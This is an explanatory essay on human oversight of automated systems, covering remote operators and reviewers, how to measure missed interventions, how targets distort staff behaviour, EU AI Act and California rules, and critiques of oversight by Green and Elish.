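A standby operator can't make up for a shortage of time. Drivers in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed needed roughly 8.7 seconds in all, and slower people need more. If a machine can give only three seconds' notice, its designers should have it handle the emergency itself, because training can't make the standby operator a reliable fallback.

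The incident team needs authority most. During the San Francisco blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. A written limit would help, such as a rule that the duty manager stops new trips once 50 vehicles are waiting for an answer. In the earlier example, where ten agents face a backlog growing by 20 requests a minute, the queue would reach that limit in two and a half minutes. The manager's pay should not depend on keeping the service running.

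### Why one person can seldom do all four

Guidance and takeover need attention at different moments and for different lengths of time. Suppose a remote operator spends half her time answering requests for guidance, each of which takes exactly 30 seconds, and also has to respond within ten seconds when a vehicle needs a takeover. Half of the takeover alerts arrive while she is answering a request, and in two-thirds of those cases the answer has more than ten seconds left. If she finishes each answer first, she responds too late to one alert in three. If she drops the answer, the vehicle that requested help has to wait again, and she has to make sense of a new scene in a hurry.

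Having operators alternate short spells on standby with desk work seems better than giving them other work during standby. The other work may keep them awake, but in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, having other tasks made people monitor badly.

The jobs of reviewing and investigating conflict for another reason. A reviewer who investigates her own approvals has an interest in finding that each was reasonable given the information she had. Emergencies also tend to require every job at once. During the blackout, vehicles sent more requests in the same hours that city staff called the hotline, so anyone who had both jobs would have been neglecting one.

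Advising and reviewing combine well in one role if the machine can wait safely, since both are desk work on one case at a time. A small hospital may have only one doctor to do everything at night. Its managers can't add people, but they can reduce the number of alerts and make sure the doctor's failure to answer never triggers an action by the software.

### What to measure

Each job needs its own measure, and each measure needs an exposure.

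| Measure | What to record | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance requests | Every request by type, whether or not anyone answered; the median, 95th percentile and worst answer time | Miles or tasks, with a note of every change to the asking threshold |
| Overrides | Whether the reviewer was right, in samples of both accepted and declined recommendations | All recommendations |
| Takeovers | Whether each was forced, precautionary or planned, and the evidence for that label | Miles or hours in automated mode, by type of road or task |
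| Missed interventions | Cases from audits of quiet periods, and results on planted tests | Supervised hours without an intervention |
| Harm | Crashes, injuries, damaged files, and delays to other people | All miles, patients or tasks, including unsupervised ones |

The experts who judge the overrides shouldn't know what the reviewer chose or how the case turned out, because both would colour their judgement.

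Missed interventions take the most work to find. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 supervised hours in a month, with 400 forced takeovers. Its engineers cut the quiet periods into about 600,000 one-minute clips. A program flags 12,000 of them because another road user came close or the time to collision was short. Auditors watch 1,500 flagged clips chosen at random and find 12 missed interventions. That rate of 0.8% implies 96 missed interventions across all 12,000 flagged clips.

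The auditors also watch 1,500 of the 588,000 unflagged clips, because checking only the flagged clips would not reveal what the program fails to flag. They find no missed interventions. By the rule of three, the true rate in the unflagged clips could still be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%, which would mean another 1,176 missed interventions. To lower that ceiling to 100, they would have to watch about 17,600 clips, or nearly 300 hours of video, without finding any.

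Auditors look for rare events too, so they will miss some. The company can estimate how many by mixing clips with known answers into their work. If they catch 70% of the planted cases, the 12 they found in real footage suggest that the sample held about 17, and the estimate for all the flagged clips rises from 96 to 137.

With that estimate, the company can separate the machine's performance from the supervisors', which a takeover count alone can't do. In the earlier takeover formula, *N* × *p* is the number of situations that the machine cannot get through safely, and *h* is the share of those in which the person steps in. It follows that

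forced takeovers + missed interventions = *N* × *p*

forced takeovers ÷ (forced takeovers + missed interventions) = *h*

Here the machine couldn't handle 400 + 137 = 537 situations, and the drivers caught 400 of them, or 74%. Both figures leave out any failures in the unflagged clips, so the total is probably too low and the percentage too high. They also depend on how accurately the company distinguishes forced takeovers from precautionary ones.

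### Four patterns

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers fall and missed interventions rise | Supervisors have stopped watching, or they see the danger but fear a reprimand | Cabin video of the missed cases shows whether they were looking | A second operator or shorter spells if they weren't; no more reprimands if they were |
| Requests fall and unaided errors rise | Engineers raised the asking threshold, or the new software is overconfident | Run recorded scenes through both versions with the same threshold | Lower the threshold, or recalibrate the software |
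| Overrides rise and a smaller share are justified | Reviewers dismiss recommendations unread, or they read them but have lost trust in the machine | Their sensitivity falls towards zero in the first case and holds steady in the second | Fewer alerts and more time, or evidence of the machine's record |
| Takeovers rise while missed interventions and harm stay level | The software is worse, the routes are harder, or new staff are nervous | Compare forced and precautionary takeovers on the same routes | Withdraw the update if forced takeovers rose there; otherwise mostly leave the staff alone |

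The first pattern is the most dangerous because it looks like progress. Suppose a fleet had 30 forced takeovers, 30 precautionary takeovers and 10 missed interventions in the 1,000 hours before an update, and 20 of each in the 1,000 hours after it. Takeovers fell by a third, from 60 to 40. But forced takeovers and missed interventions total 40 in both periods, so the software is no better, and drivers now catch only half of the dangerous situations, down from 75%.

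Suppose instead that forced takeovers had fallen from 30 to 6 and missed interventions from 10 to 4. The machine would then have encountered 10 dangerous situations, down from 40, while the drivers' catch rate would have fallen from 75% to 60%. The update would have worked, but the drivers would have become less alert, so the company should keep the update and work on restoring their alertness.

Chance can produce either pattern with numbers this small, so managers should use the table to decide what to investigate, and wait for the findings before they retrain or discipline anyone.

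### When a measure becomes a target

Staff who learn that their pay or job depends on a count will change the count, and they can do it without improving anything. A safety driver who suspects danger weighs two outcomes for herself. If she takes over needlessly, it costs her *k*. If she does nothing and the danger is real, it costs her *m*. She does better to take over when the chance of danger is greater than

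*k* / (*k* + *m*)

Suppose *m* is 100 and *k* is 1, the mild embarrassment of braking for nothing. She takes over whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above 1%. Her company then starts reprimanding drivers for needless takeovers, which raises *k* to 10 and her threshold to 9%. She watches the road as closely as before, but no longer takes over when she thinks the chance of danger is 5%. The log records fewer precautionary takeovers, as the company intended, and somewhat fewer forced ones.

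Rewarding reviewers for agreement does similar damage. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and managers want fewer than 5% overridden. Even a reviewer who can spot every error has to accept more than 50 wrong recommendations to meet the target. A minimum override rate fails too. If only 20 recommendations are wrong and managers expect reviewers to override 10% to prove they are paying attention, at least 80 of the overrides will be mistakes.

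The effects of speed targets are harder to notice. An adviser who has to answer in 20 seconds on average will rush the hard questions, unless managers exclude the time needed to examine each question properly.

Managers can still use intervention counts from the ordinary log to decide what to investigate, but it is safer to attach consequences to results on planted tests, where someone knows the right answer. If staff learn to recognise the planted tests, they can start working to do well on those alone. A company might also promise not to discipline anyone for a takeover made in good faith, and to treat a reported mistake more leniently than a hidden one. It would have to keep that promise even when a takeover annoys an important passenger.

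### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems mainly in two articles. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, decline or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

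Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Together the two articles cover information, authority and training. They don't mention time or workload, though a strict regulator could argue that a reviewer with 400 proposals a day lacks the necessary support. They also set no minimum for how many errors the overseer has to catch, so a deployer could keep perfect logs and employ trained, authorised reviewers who approve everything.

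Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change their wording. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry trade body. The December 2027 date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These include some tools that courts and public agencies use to make decisions about people.

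Much of supervised autonomy will fall outside the two articles. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own European safety laws, so Article 14 does not bind a robotaxi maker directly. The Omnibus has now put machinery in the same position. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead, and those should apply by 2 August 2028.

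Most coding agents are not high-risk systems either. The closest the Act comes to imposing a duty on companies that use them is its article on AI literacy, which required companies to ensure that staff understood the systems they worked with. The European Union weakened this requirement too, and companies now have to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy. A company could comply by offering a course, without checking whether its developers read the commands they approve.

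### California's rules for remote staff

California has more detailed rules. Those that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 distinguish three kinds of worker.

| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit from the state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving record | Licence for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash; no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years | Same | Valid licence |
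| Training | Time behind the wheel, defensive driving, recovery from hazards | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Limits on working hours for heavy vehicles | The company must assess the risk and describe how it will reduce it; limits on hours for heavy vehicles | No specific duty |
| Staffing | A driver for each test vehicle | The company describes how it assigns people | The company describes how it decides how many people it needs |

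The California DMV's rules for remote staff also cover vehicles in commercial service, under a separate article. Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* mentions licensing, permits and training for "remote drivers and assistants", but only the drivers need a permit. The DMV had proposed permits for both but dropped them for assistants after commenters pointed out that assistants don't drive. It added that permits would be a burden because assistants "may frequently enter or leave a manufacturer's employment".

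A permit mainly lets the state check someone's driving record, which has little to do with whether they can read a blurred picture of a stop sign, so this was probably the right decision. High turnover is a worse argument for it, because if assistants often leave, many of those on duty will be new, and the state has more reason to check their training.

Certification by type of request is the most promising part. An assistant may answer only the kinds of question that the company has trained and assessed them for. But the company decides what counts as a type. If "identify an object" is a single type, someone who has practised on plastic bags could become certified to judge a school bus's signals. The rules require assessments that are "sufficient" to show a person's readiness, but set no pass mark.

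They also set no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer. Their time limits protect the emergency services. Under these provisions, which Digital Policy Alert records as taking effect on 1 July 2026, operators of driverless cars must answer an official's call within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation, and direct their fleets away from an emergency zone within two minutes of a message. Both rules respond to real failures, such as the 53 minutes that San Francisco's staff once spent on hold. But in another surge, a company could meet the 30-second limit by moving staff from the vehicles' queue to the telephones, which would make the queue grow faster.

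The training rule for test drivers requires companies to match a driver's experience to the system's "technical maturity", but it doesn't specify whether more mature systems call for more or less experienced drivers. By Bainbridge's argument, the most mature software needs the best-prepared people, but a manager might reasonably assign beginners to it because it seldom needs intervention.

### The unfinished federal rules

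No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated vehicle must drive or what its remote staff must be able to do. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. Later that month, according to the piece, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards. The piece proposes that these standards also cover remote staff, so that regulators would know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them, and how quickly it can withdraw the helper's authority.

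Congress might act separately. In March 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill on the location of remote assistants, signal latency, qualifications and reporting. The announcement contained no draft limits. The reporting requirement could do the most good, especially if it covered answer times and set a common definition of a request. A latency limit would matter mainly for remote drivers, and a rule on location would not have prevented the school-bus error in Austin.

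Until NHTSA finishes its standards or Congress passes a law, the duties of remote staff depend mostly on the state where the car is driving. A company that certifies its assistants for California may apply the same standard in Texas, but is not required to.

### Two objections to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubts that rules like these protect anyone. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Because the oversight still looks like a safeguard, it also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or contested algorithm. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only advises.

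The bail study supports much of this, since most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. But Green's first point is too strong as a general rule, because Allegheny's hotline workers resisted some of their tool's errors when they had information it lacked. Whether people can oversee a machine depends on the job they have been given, and an agency can find out whether its own staff can do so.

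His second point doesn't depend on how well people perform. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide whom to investigate for fraud, and the public considers some of the software's data unfair to use. A reviewer who catches every miscalculation would still approve investigations based on that data, since the software would be doing what its designers intended. Better oversight might even help keep such a system in use.

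In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who serves as a **moral crumple zone** protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure, though they may have had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings.

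Her argument changes how one should read the cause given in an accident report. "The operator failed to intervene" may be true but leave out who decided how much time, information and practice the operator would have. The Tempe crash is a mixed case because the operator was watching television, but Uber had removed the second operator and delayed the car's response to emergencies. Arizona prosecuted only the operator.

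Article 26 could work for or against the overseer. It requires the deployer to provide training, authority and support, but it also means that when an error occurs, a particular person will have had the job of catching it. Elish's theory predicts that this person will take the blame even if their authority existed only on paper.

### Testing oversight before deployment

The best reply to both objections is to treat oversight as a component that may fail, and to test it before anyone relies on it. The company or agency has ordinary staff do the real job, with the real workload, and stages errors for which it knows the correct response. It decides beforehand what share of these errors the staff must catch. If they catch fewer, it changes the job or the machine, or doesn't deploy the system.

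Such a test needs many cases. If a team catches all 60 of 60 staged dangers, the company can be 95% confident that the team misses no more than about 5%. If it catches 58, the true share missed could be as high as about 10%. Staging all 60 in one afternoon would make them easier to catch, because people are better at finding common targets. At one staged danger every 40 hours, the test would take 2,400 hours, or two working weeks for each of 30 operators, which is feasible for a company with a fleet. It would show how the team performs but very little about any individual, since each operator would meet only about two dangers.

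Green makes a similar proposal, under which an agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Anthropic's test with planted commands shows how useful this evidence can be. Without it, the high approval rate could have looked like trust the agent had earned. But users had been approving commands for many months before anyone published such a measurement.

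Testing operators with staged errors has several weaknesses. People usually know when they are being tested, and a newly trained operator may be far more alert in the second week than a year later, so the company would have to keep testing operators for as long as it relied on them. The tests also cover only errors that somebody thought of, so a team that catches every late braking and every missed red light may still freeze at a fault that nobody imagined. The organisation that runs the test normally wants to deploy the system, and if it is allowed to adjust the job and try again as often as it likes, it will eventually pass by luck. An outside examiner who sees every attempt would prevent this, but neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor California's rules for remote staff require one.

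A successful test also doesn't fix the unfair fraud investigations. Green's proposal therefore has a second stage, in which the public examines the agency's case and must approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm. The reviewers' performance is evidence for that decision but can't replace it.

Test results could help or hurt a driver who fails to prevent a crash. If most people tested in the same role also fail to prevent that kind of crash, she has strong evidence that the job was at fault. If most succeed, the results count against her, even if she was well rested for the test and crashed in the ninth hour of a night shift. California already requires companies to keep a list of who is certified to handle which requests. If an assistant gives a vehicle a wrong answer, the company could use that list to show that it had trained the assistant properly, while saying much less about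 how many other vehicles were waiting.
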